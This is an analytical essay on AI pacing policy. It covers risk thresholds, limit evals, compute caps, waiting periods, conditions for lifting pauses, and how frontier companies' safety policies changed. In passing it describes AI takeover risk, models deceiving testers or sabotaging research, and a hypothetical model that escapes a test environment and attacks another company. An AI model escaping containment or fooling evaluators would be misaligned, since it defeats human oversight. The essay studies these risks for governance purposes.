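Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within about a year. If the tripwire is the ability to help a novice make a weapon, the limit eval might be helping a novice with a safe laboratory task that is just as difficult. A model that does well on this test may still lack the dangerous ability, but the developer has no practical way to show that. Karnofsky would then assume there is a strong chance that the model has the ability, and act accordingly. With this rule, a developer knows what to do when its tests have become too easy, which many policies leave unspecified.

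*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), from a group convened by the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes that all companies use the same scale to sort AI systems by expected harm, with the protections for each tier fixed in advance. In its example, a 1 percent chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5 percent chance unacceptable. The group would use numbers where the data allow it, as in cybersecurity. Where the estimates are too uncertain, it would describe a harmful scenario in detail and set a lower tier for when only part of that scenario appears. It would base tiers on capability alone only if neither method worked.

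With tiers of this kind, a model's classification can change even when the model doesn't. If someone discovers a new way around the model's safeguards, or a skilled criminal group appears, the expected harm rises and the model may move up a tier. A threshold based only on capability would miss this. But a company cannot estimate the abilities of criminal groups by itself, so Caputo and colleagues want governments to supply that information.

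They also think that governments and the public should decide how much risk is acceptable. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) also object to companies setting the thresholds alone. Companies can currently leave key terms in their thresholds undefined. For example, Stelling and colleagues found a policy whose thresholds referred to "material uplift" without specifying an amount.

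Other industries offer methods for setting a threshold, but no obvious number to copy. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those limits, under a principle common in British safety regulation, operators must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Two limits would suit Karnofsky's grey zone better than one, because a company would have to start reducing risk before anyone had proved that a model is dangerous.

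### A ceiling of 1 percent a month

The AI Futures Project's risk threshold for the worst possible outcome is about 1 percent a month for each company. The example calculation behind it covers the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In it, development at full speed makes this period last 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Requiring companies to make a case for safety would reduce the risk to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China.

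With three frontier companies, 18 months contain 54 company-months. If each carries the same risk h, the chance of getting through all of them is e^(−54h). A total risk of 40 percent means that this chance is 0.6, so

h = −ln(0.6) / 54 ≈ 0.0095

or 0.95 percent a month. The AI Futures Project treats this as an average, and would allow more in the riskier later months.

The result depends heavily on how long the period lasts. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. If the companies used that year to go more slowly, the period would grow from 18 months to 30, and a total risk of 40 percent would allow each of three companies only 0.57 percent a month. If the government left the ceiling at 1 percent, the three could together create a total risk of about 60 percent over the 30 months. Adding a fourth company would raise the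 permitted total over the original 18 months to just over half. The government could avoid this problem by setting a ceiling on the total and dividing it among the companies and months.

US aviation rules allow no more than a one in a billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing. Spread evenly over a month, a 0.95 percent risk is about 1.3 in 100,000 per hour, or 13,000 times the aviation limit, and the event is far worse than a plane crash. The AI Futures Project calls its threshold "enormously high" and argues that even this might be extremely hard to meet.

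Aviation regulators set a level of safety that manufacturers must reach before anyone flies, whereas the AI Futures Project estimates what the United States could achieve without falling behind China. The Project would relax the ceiling if China sped up. Its number is therefore weak evidence of what risk people would accept if they had a choice. Someone who considers a 40 percent chance of takeover intolerable could accept the whole calculation and still conclude that companies should not enter this period until other countries agree to slow down too.

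### Are such numbers too subjective?

Many people doubt that anyone can estimate these probabilities well enough to regulate by them. Koessler and colleagues share much of this doubt because past incidents are few, the worst events are rare, and nobody fully understands why AI systems fail. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that this lack of reliable estimates is why evaluators of biological and similar risks rely so much on uplift trials.

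The method used to combine estimates can decide whether a company exceeds the threshold. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1, 0.5 and 5 percent. Their average, about 1.9 percent, is well over a 1 percent ceiling, but their median, 0.5 percent, is well under it. The AI Futures Project would use a weighted average, which gives great influence to the most worried assessor. The event being estimated also needs a definition. A takeover might count as complete when a company's chief executive can no longer switch off its data centre, or only after a billion deaths, by which time governments may have lost the power to respond.

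A November 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal is more broadly sceptical. Its writers, who have spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental catastrophe, accept that AI brings real risks but distrust "seemingly precise" claims about disaster. They want people to examine the pathways and assumptions behind such claims. This is a good objection to a single overall probability of doom. It applies less to a model like Righetti's, which sets out the pathway step by step so that a critic can reject one assumption and recalculate the result. But a list of steps can also give a false sense of rigour. Jackson and colleagues warn that two groups using different structures for the same danger might be unable to compare their results.

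Koessler and colleagues point out, however, that a company that releases a model accepts some level of risk whether or not it puts a number on it. Setting a limit in advance makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk turned up was acceptable, though it also gives the company a stronger reason to produce a low estimate. They recommend that companies use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding about a particular model. This is the most defensible use of present estimates, because Righetti's range is too wide for deciding whether one model may go ahead but good enough to show that a 10-point uplift deserves expensive safeguards.

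### Safety margins

Capabilities keep improving while developers test a model and respond to the result. If capability doubles every d months and testing and response take t months, capability grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) before the safeguards are ready. With a doubling time of seven months and a delay of three months, the factor is 2^(3/7), or about 1.35, so the trigger should be at about 74 percent of the dangerous level.

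METR's latest estimate for the time horizon is a doubling every 3.6 months, which calls for a much larger margin:

| Time needed to test and respond | Trigger if capability doubles every 7 months | Trigger if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% of the dangerous level | 56% |
| 6 months | 55% | 31% |
| 12 months | 30% | 10% |
| 24 months | 9% | 1% |

The trigger also depends on the time between tests. A company that tests every two months may discover a crossing two months late, so a response time of three months becomes five. This lowers the trigger in the slower case from 74 to 61 percent.

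Measurement error requires a further margin. If a test may miss a fifth of a model's ability, the 74 percent falls to about 59 percent. Caputo and colleagues would match the margin to the likely error in each field and make it larger in the higher tiers, where a mistake would do more harm. The error in METR's time horizon can be larger than the rest of the margin, since the top of the range for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than five times the central estimate.

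These calculations assume that a doubling means the same thing at every level, which Fithian's analysis of METR's tasks contradicts. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. A trigger at 9 percent of the dangerous level, let alone 1 percent, would be impractical because it would catch a great many harmless models. Preparations that take this long therefore have to begin without waiting for a test result, and a conditional rule can then govern the quicker steps.

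### Thresholds for AI research automation

For AI research automation, most proposals use the speed of progress as the threshold, because faster progress could lead to many different harms. Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, would treat a model as very dangerous if it could triple the pace of a company's software progress compared with 2020 to 2023. Software progress means better algorithms, data and tools, rather than more computing power. If the compute needed to reach a given capability used to halve every 12 months, tripling the pace would make it halve every four months, so it would fall to an eighth in a year. Davidson compares this improvement to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 without any extra training compute.

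Davidson builds in a margin by setting the warning sign at a doubling of the pace of progress. If the company made three years' worth of progress in 18 months and AI was plausibly the reason, it would have to pause unless it had strong protections in place. The long period reduces the chance that a lucky run of discoveries triggers the warning.

But it also delays the alarm. Suppose the pace doubles every year. By the time the average over the past 18 months has reached twice the old pace, the current pace is about 3.2 times the old one, so the company has passed the dangerous level before it sees the warning. Davidson allows a shorter test, one year's progress in six months, if AI is very likely the cause. Under the same assumption, that test would trigger the alarm at about 2.4 times the old pace, which leaves some margin.

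Davidson adds a separate warning sign for more sudden jumps, which is whether AI can carry out many research tasks on its own. A company might choose ten tasks and argue that a model that cannot do five of them will not speed up progress much. The tasks have to be easy enough that no model could fail the test and still triple the pace of progress.

METR estimates that Anthropic's capability scores are growing 1.9 times as fast as before, which is close to Davidson's warning level. The two figures are not the same quantity, because METR measured capability as a whole and used a more recent baseline than Davidson. Karnofsky's tripwire compares the pace with 2022 to 2024, so a company that had already sped up by then would show less acceleration on his measure than on Davidson's. Anterola and colleagues would look for a model that breaks the existing trend in AI progress. Such a rule must specify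 whether one large jump, such as the one at Mythos, is enough or whether the faster growth must continue.

Clymer and colleagues, who come from Chinese and Western institutions, wrote their paper after a workshop of 20 experts. They propose two thresholds. A company reaches Threshold One when losing its AI agents would reduce the productivity of its software research more than losing half of its engineers and researchers would. If output is proportional to the number of staff, this happens once AI has doubled their productivity. Anthropic's employees reported a gain of about 12 times, so they would have to have overstated it about sixfold for the company to be below the threshold.

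AI agents cross Threshold Two if they could quickly reach catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year, by improving themselves or other systems. They would have to be able to do this with less than 100 times the training compute of the leading developers and help from only a handful of people with general technical skills. Catastrophic capabilities are those that could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. This threshold describes the danger better than a measure of speed does, but nobody can observe it directly, and Clymer and colleagues propose no metric for it. They call both thresholds communication tools, not triggers for action. A regulator could use Threshold One to decide when a company must improve its oversight of AI agents, since it measures how much the company depends on them. Crossing it would not by itself be a good reason to stop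 development, because a company can depend heavily on AI without improving its models much faster.

### What forecasters would conclude from a test result

A threshold on research ability is useful only if the test result predicts a dangerous acceleration. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, an August 2025 pilot survey conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters about this link. They estimated the chance that, at some point before 2029, AI would make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The measure of progress combined better algorithms with greater computing power.

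| | AI experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

If AI completed the month-long projects, the two groups would almost agree, mainly because the superforecasters would change their minds. Neither group would learn much from AI beating people on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, because many of them already expected this by 2027. A regulator who wants sceptics to take a threshold seriously should therefore choose tests that the sceptics do not expect models to pass. Models may be close to passing a month-long test. At the current rate, METR's time horizon would grow from a working week to a working month in about seven months, though models may take longer to reach that level on open-ended research.

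The experts and superforecasters agreed about acceleration but not about harm. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 and a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year. The experts' median estimate was above 18 percent for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. Both groups raised their estimates when asked to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. These medians are fragile because the survey had so few participants, who sometimes disagreed by several orders of magnitude, and METR describes the medians as only suggestive. If larger surveys find the same pattern, people who disagree this much about the risk could still agree on which research test to watch, but not on a ceiling for the probability of catastrophe.

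## What happens when a threshold is crossed, and when development may speed up

People who agree on a test and a threshold can still disagree about what a company must do once its model crosses that threshold. The company might have to improve its filters or stop training. These requirements affect different stages of development, so a company can comply fully with some of them while building more capable models as fast as before.

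| Response | What it slows | What continues | How a company could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra safeguards | Anything that has to wait for them | Training, internal use and release once they work | Install weak protections |
| Delayed release | Use by the public, including misuse | Training and internal use | Release a version just below the threshold |
| Limits on internal deployment | Staff's use of the new model | Training, and research with older models | Call capability research safety research |
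| Waiting period | Research done by the newest model | Research with the previous model | Same, or bring in improvements in small steps |
| Minimum compute shares | Experiments and training | Service to customers, published safety research | Buy back training data that a customer made with the model |
| Halt to training | New models | Use of existing models | Stockpile data for the day the halt ends |

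### Safeguards, release and internal use

Extra safeguards are the mildest response because work continues once they are in place. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that by the end of November 2026 Anthropic had begun to require computing clusters with tightly restricted access for training and running its most sensitive models. This makes the models harder to steal and need not slow development much. A requirement for safeguards seriously slows development only when a company doesn't know how to meet it.

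Delaying a release protects the public from misuse and gives defenders time to prepare. But the company's staff can still use the model to write code, run experiments and produce training data for its successor, so ChinaTalk does not count such delays as pacing. If a company held every model back for six months while the time horizon METR measures kept doubling every 3.6 months, its best internal model on each release day would have about 3.2 times the time horizon of the model being released. The delay might also speed up internal research a little, because chips that would have served the new model to customers are free for experiments. In the longer run, lost revenue would leave the company with less money for compute, so the net effect is hard to predict.

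A developer can also keep releasing models while it delays training new ones. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic released three new models in the same autumn that it postponed its next training run.

Limits on internal deployment address AI research automation more directly. A company can restrict a new model to a few staff, require human approval for what it does, or keep it out of research altogether. Anthropic has delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Customers may not notice such a limit. The AI Futures Project likes the idea of releasing each model to the public before its developer uses it for AI research, because this would give society time to respond. That order makes sense only if the safeguards against misuse work, because otherwise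 the public would get the dangerous model first.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period limits internal deployment for a fixed time. Amodei wants a law that would stop companies from using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones for the first 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself and may lengthen it. The period starts when training ends. During it, staff may still use the model for security and safety research if the company has confirmed that it is safe to use internally, Mynavi News reports. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without people intervening or understanding what it did.

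Each wait costs less time than its own length, because researchers carry on with the previous model. Let w be the length of the wait and r the factor by which the new model would speed up research compared with the old one. During the wait, the company gets through only 1/r of the work it could have done with the new model, so the wait sets the next model back by

w × (1 − 1/r)

If the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast, a 60-day wait delays research by 20 days. If it would make research only 1.1 times as fast, the delay is about five days. These figures apply if the next model takes more than 60 days to build. The delays add up over several generations of models, and they are longer when the jumps between models are larger. A waiting period therefore has the most effect during a rapid acceleration, and people who expect none give up little by agreeing to the wait.

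Two groups have used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the total delay. The figures below for research and white-collar work are from Lifland, and those for superintelligence are from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
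|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 in Lifland's estimates) | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent because they come from the same model. Lifland's estimates are medians of wide distributions. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his waiting period would delay them by less than that.

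The real delay could be even shorter. For the longer wait, Lifland assumes that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might introduce a large improvement as a series of small ones to avoid the wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a definition that would help, under which a new model would have to wait if it was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Small improvements would then eventually add up to one large enough to require a wait.

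In annawang's version, the developer would file a hash (a short fingerprint of the exact weights) with an auditor, which would start the waiting period. The wait would initially be 10 days and might rise to 90, since some problems take longer to find in more capable models. The developer could keep training the model in the meantime. annawang decided against blocking further training because developers would then submit fewer versions for testing, and better training methods would accumulate unused until the wait ended. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named version early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

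Exceptions for safety research leave another gap. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between safety work and capability work, and much research is both. A company could also break the rule on computers that nobody monitors. Lifland (2026) therefore argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even a rule that doesn't mention compute depends on auditors being able to see how the company uses its compute.

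### Shares of compute

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed its four options as a rough sequence, starting with the one that needs the least preparation. A government could begin with a temporary pause, then switch to either minimum compute shares or a rule about the age of models used in research, and move to a cap on assessed risk once it had competent assessors.

Under the minimum shares of 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, companies would keep earning money from their existing models, so the rule would cost them less than a halt. The remaining 5 percent would have to cover experiments, training and any AI systems doing capability research.

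Companies would have to publish the results of the safety research and nearly all of the code, because a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research. If a company used this compute to improve its models, it would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But if companies had to publish too much, they would keep their best code out of the research, which would make it less useful. The AI Futures Project would allow some code to stay secret, start with a share of perhaps 5 percent, and raise it to 25 percent once the arrangement was producing safety research without much capability progress.

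The customer share also has a loophole. A company could let another firm generate training data with its model and then buy the data, or it could train on its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree to do neither.

The analysis assumed that the safety research would help capabilities about as much as another 5 percent of compute, so the rule would be equivalent to leaving 10 percent for capability research. It found that the rule would gain a good deal of time, most of it while models were still relatively weak.

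In November, Larsen and Dean proposed a simpler rule in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), a cap on the share of compute that goes to capability research. The company in their example starts by spending 64 percent of its compute on this research. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration driven by automating AI research) by a year. They think this is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up something more durable.

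A percentage cap also weakens as a company grows. If the total compute of the company in the example doubled every year, 15 percent of it would be as much compute as the original 64 percent after about 25 months. Serving more customers would help pay for this growth. A regulator could keep the cap from weakening by lowering the percentage each year or capping the absolute amount.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a reason to consider how fast compute grows after an initial cut. In its theoretical model, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute for experiments and training, so halving compute growth would lengthen a doubling time of 3.6 months to 7.2. A one-time percentage cut would lower the amount of compute but let it keep growing at the old rate. However, the model excludes the possibility that AI systems could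 drive an explosion in progress through better software alone, which is the case that most worries supporters of these rules.

A complete halt is the most severe response. The AI Futures Project would enforce one by requiring companies to use all their compute for outside customers or leave it idle. Companies could still stockpile training data in advance, and their staff could find cheaper ways to run existing models. Halting only large training runs delays dangerous capabilities much less. In Lifland's modelling, Anthropic's six-week training delay, during which research continued, delays them by only two or three days, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

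### Buying time at the right stage

The AI Futures Project objects to a constant compute share mainly because it adds time at the wrong stage. The project argues that going too fast is most dangerous late in the intelligence explosion, when extra time is also more useful because people have more capable AI systems to help with alignment and governance.

Suppose that, at full speed, an early stage would last 24 months and a late, dangerous stage would last 6, and that the United States is willing to use up its lead of about 12 months. Slowing both stages by the same proportion would stretch the total from 30 months to 42, adding 9.6 months to the early stage and only 2.4 to the late one. Using the whole delay in the late stage would lengthen that stage from 6 months to 18.

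The rule that only models at least nine months old may help with AI research is better in this respect. The AI Futures Project expects it to allow faster progress than the compute shares at low levels of capability, and slower progress at high ones. It would also postpone the point at which AI systems could sabotage research or align the next model to themselves. Exceptions for safety research would make the rule harder to enforce.

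But the AI Futures Project acknowledges that a plan to slow down later may fail because the government changes its mind or notices too late that the dangerous stage has begun. It adds that slowing early sets a precedent and gives regulators practice. If companies' security is poor, spending more time at lower levels of capability also limits what thieves can steal. The project's members all favour a moderate trial now, but disagree about whether aggressive pacing should start before AI can fully automate coding.

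In August the AI Futures Project thought a cap on assessed risk was the best option in principle. By the end of November, Lifland preferred compute caps to blocking models that reach a capability threshold without adequate safety. He still thinks the government should be able to block dangerous models, but he expects disputes over which ones are dangerous, given the state of risk assessment. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine a compute cap with a limit on which models companies may use for research. The cap would slow development immediately, and the limit on models would have more effect later.

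### Moving resources towards safety and wider use

The Institute for Progress (IFP) would use a threshold to trigger the shift of staff and compute that Fist and Khan describe. IFP would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed the threshold for one of them, the government would give it incentives to move resources out of that research. Those resources could go into safety work, running existing models for more people, and building applications such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes.

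Both plans would move compute to customers and safety research. By default, the AI Futures Project would restrict all capability research at frontier companies once the rule was in force, while IFP would leave most of it unrestricted. IFP thinks that even paced AI research might improve models much faster than they improve today, which would not satisfy anyone who wants pacing to keep progress near its current speed.

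IFP would judge near-term policies by whether they target only serious and irreversible harms, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, have benefits even if the risks prove small, avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and avoid creating a regulator that is likely to misuse its powers. These criteria can conflict. For example, targeting only dangerous research requires someone to decide which research is dangerous, and this gives a regulator discretion it could misuse.

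The plan is also less complete than the compute proposals. IFP does not say where the thresholds should be, how much compute should move or what incentives would be strong enough. It recommends that CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, write guidelines for managing rapid improvements in capability. Until guidelines like these exist, a company could cross a reasonable threshold without anyone knowing what it should do next.

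### When the evidence should lift a limit

The evidence for lifting a limit should address the reason it was imposed. If a company stopped development because thieves could steal its model's weights, the relevant test is whether outside experts can steal them in a serious attempt, not whether the model scores better on honesty. If it stopped because testers could not tell whether a model was deceiving them, passing the same tests again adds little evidence.

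A calculation shows how much evidence a company may need. Suppose assessors put the chance that a model is dangerous at 20 percent, and the rule allows 1 percent. The odds of danger have to fall from 1:4 to 1:99, so the evidence has to be about 25 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is dangerous. Now suppose safe models pass a certain test 90 percent of the time and dangerous ones pass it 30 percent of the time. Passing one such test reduces the chance of danger to about 8 percent, and passing three independent ones reduces it to 0.9 percent.

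If one dangerous model in ten can fool all three tests, passing them reduces the chance that the model is dangerous only to about 4 percent. Adding more tests that the same models can fool would never bring it below about 2.4 percent. The developer would need a different kind of evidence, for example that the model lacks the skills to deceive its testers, or that monitoring and restrictions would contain it even if it tried to cause harm.

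A company with such evidence should be allowed to go faster, because otherwise the rule would lose the incentive for safety work that Painter describes. The AI Futures Project adds that progress backed by a strong safety case would give people more time to use capable models for safety research. The government might raise the share of compute a company can use for capability research from 15 to 30 percent under a compute cap, or shorten the wait from 90 days to 30 under a waiting period.

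Such adjustments are easier than switching between a full halt and no limit. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof favours caps that rise at an adjustable rate, or taxes that can change, because nobody knows in advance when extra time will be most useful. A full pause at the wrong moment would also stop people from learning when the right moment is.

Suddenly lifting a limit is also risky. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on training compute leads to unusually fast progress later only if companies suddenly escape the limit and can then largely catch up to where they would have been. Suppose a halt lasts a year and companies double their computing capacity during it. As soon as the halt ended, a company could start a training run twice as large as any it could have run before, and use a year of new ideas in it. A regulator could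 avoid much of this jump by capping the size of the first run after the halt and requiring tests before allowing a larger one.

### Speeding up because a rival does

A limit might also loosen when a rival goes faster, as the AI Futures Project's ceiling on risk would if China sped up. Rodriguez explains that OpenAI, under its 2025 safety framework, might similarly relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

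Relaxing safeguards because a rival has done so makes more sense for some dangers than for others. If a rival has already released a model that helps people attack computer networks, a second company's filters prevent less harm, because attackers can use the rival's model. Takeover risk is different, since a rival's uncontrolled model does not make a company's own model safer. If two companies each create an independent 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the total chance is about 2 percent. If both relax their safeguards and each chance rises to 3 percent, the total is almost 6 percent.

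A company can still argue that falling behind would put more reckless developers in the lead. But each company can say this about the others, so a rule that grants relief on that argument alone could loosen everyone's limits in turn. Relief should require evidence from someone other than the company that benefits, and it should expire unless the rival is still a threat. It should also be narrow. A rival's release may justify weaker filters against misuse, but it does not justify letting an AI agent work without monitoring.

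### A pause that is neither nominal nor endless

Anthropic will postpone its training run again if it is not satisfied with its safety and security in January. Tech Trenches complains that the company alone decides what "satisfied" means, and that outsiders never saw the original schedule. Amodei also promises to stop if he comes to believe that AI cannot be built safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi finds no explanation of how he would discover this.

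Other proposals could lead to very long pauses. Lifting the halt that Scher and colleagues want depends partly on scientific consensus, which might take decades. OpenAI's Pachocki would hold all developers to common limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. A concrete milestone is a better condition than consensus, but he has not said what the milestone is or where the first limit should be.

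A fixed waiting period ends whatever the tests find, while a condition without dates can mean a delay of one day or twenty years. A rule can combine them by requiring both a minimum time and a successful test, with regular reviews if the company fails. For a model that escaped from a test environment and attacked another company, the conditions for resuming might be these:

- Outside evaluators recreate the situation 300 times with different details, and the model never escapes, which suggests a true rate below about 1 percent in similar cases.
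- Evaluators check how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test.
- Monitoring catches at least 95 of 100 escape attempts that the evaluators stage without warning.
- For the next 30 days, the model works with limited permissions.
- If the company fails, the evaluators review the case every 60 days and publish what is still missing.

The numbers are only examples, but someone should set the actual ones before the company has a model waiting. The company should be free to abandon the model and return to an earlier version, since the pause is not meant to save a particular model.

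Evaluators should not decide alone whether to keep a limit in place after repeated inconclusive reviews. A minor limit, such as monitoring an agent or keeping it off the internet, can stay until the company has better evidence. Halting all frontier training is much more disruptive, and a government that wants to continue a halt after several inconclusive reviews should have to defend that choice publicly.

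## What companies have promised, and how the promises changed

Frontier developers wrote most of the existing rules about when they must stop, and they can change them. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since, including five times in 2026. OpenAI began rewriting its policy in August 2026, as its models were approaching or reaching the policy's highest thresholds. Outsiders often struggle to tell whether a company is correcting a mistake or dropping an obligation that has become inconvenient.

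### The Seoul commitments and twelve company policies

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate protections, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published a safety policy by December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had not.

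METR checked which elements each of the twelve policies contains:

| Element | Number of policies |
|---|---|
| Protections for deployed models | 12 |
| Arrangements for accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests meant to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

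All twelve companies explain how they may change their policies, but only six set conditions for halting both deployment and development: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. Meta says in unusually plain terms that it "will stop development" if a model reaches the critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk.

METR's count shows only whether a clause exists. Stelling and colleagues graded the content of the twelve policies, using 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. The companies scored between 8 and 35 percent. A company that adopted, for each criterion, the best practice found in any of the policies would have scored only 52 percent. Stelling and colleagues also found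 that companies generally do not quantify the risk they will tolerate or specify the capability at which they would pause development.

That last finding and METR's count of eight policies with conditions for halting development can both be right, though they seem to conflict. A company can promise to stop if its safeguards are inadequate without stating what would make them inadequate. The scores also measure documents, so a careless company with a good policy would score higher than a careful one that publishes little.

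### What the three leading companies say about stopping

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, for example by helping novices make a known biological weapon. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model reaches the Critical level if it creates a new kind of threat, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. At that level OpenAI also requires sufficient safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

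The stricter level therefore affects training as well as release. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says it is very unclear how much assurance the safeguards against misuse would have to provide. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, advises on that question.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, defined as levels at which a model without protections might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.0 of its framework, the one METR surveyed, has such levels for misuse, AI research and misalignment. METR lists Google DeepMind among the companies with conditions for halting deployment and development.

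The companies also use different baselines to measure how much a model helps. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 for its High level in biology, Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI for its first level for weapons, and Anthropic uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 for its threshold on novel weapons. An old baseline matters when progress comes in small steps. Suppose each of five successive models raises the share of novices who can make a weapon by two percentage points. The fifth model then adds two points compared with the fourth, but ten points compared with having none of the five.

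Anthropic's wording on stopping is now the most conditional of the three. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of 8 July, requires the company to delay development and deployment in only two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that cross its threshold for automating AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay until it can do so or no longer has a significant lead.
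- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic must then match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does.

If Anthropic has two close competitors, one careful and one careless, neither duty applies, because Anthropic is not alone in the lead and not all of its competitors are safe. This is also when people would most want to know what the company will do. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it doesn't promise to.

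OpenAI's safety practices have changed faster than its framework. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment. It acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases. OpenAI plans to rewrite its framework, most of which dates back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The contents of the new framework will partly determine whether the requirements outlast the concern that followed the Hugging Face break-in.

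### From a promise to pause to version 3.0

Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy. The opening summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate measures. Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause even if nobody else did.

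The promise was always less firm than that. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that its text specifically mentioned revising key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. METR's original 2023 proposal also let a developer continue if its rivals' progress was dangerous enough and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using this exception and that its own development was no longer safe.

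While OpenAI's first framework was still in beta, a commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* was already calling Anthropic's presentation of the policy misleading, because the policy did not strictly require a pause and the commenter did not expect one. But in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, readers argued over Karnofsky's earlier description of if-then commitments, in which companies would delay "if needed". One commenter thought it would be strange to read this as "unless other groups are not also delaying". In the same piece, however, Karnofsky had warned that responsible companies might keep such commitments while others rushed ahead.

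Anthropic had already been changing the details before 2026:

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Commits to pause if protections are not ready |
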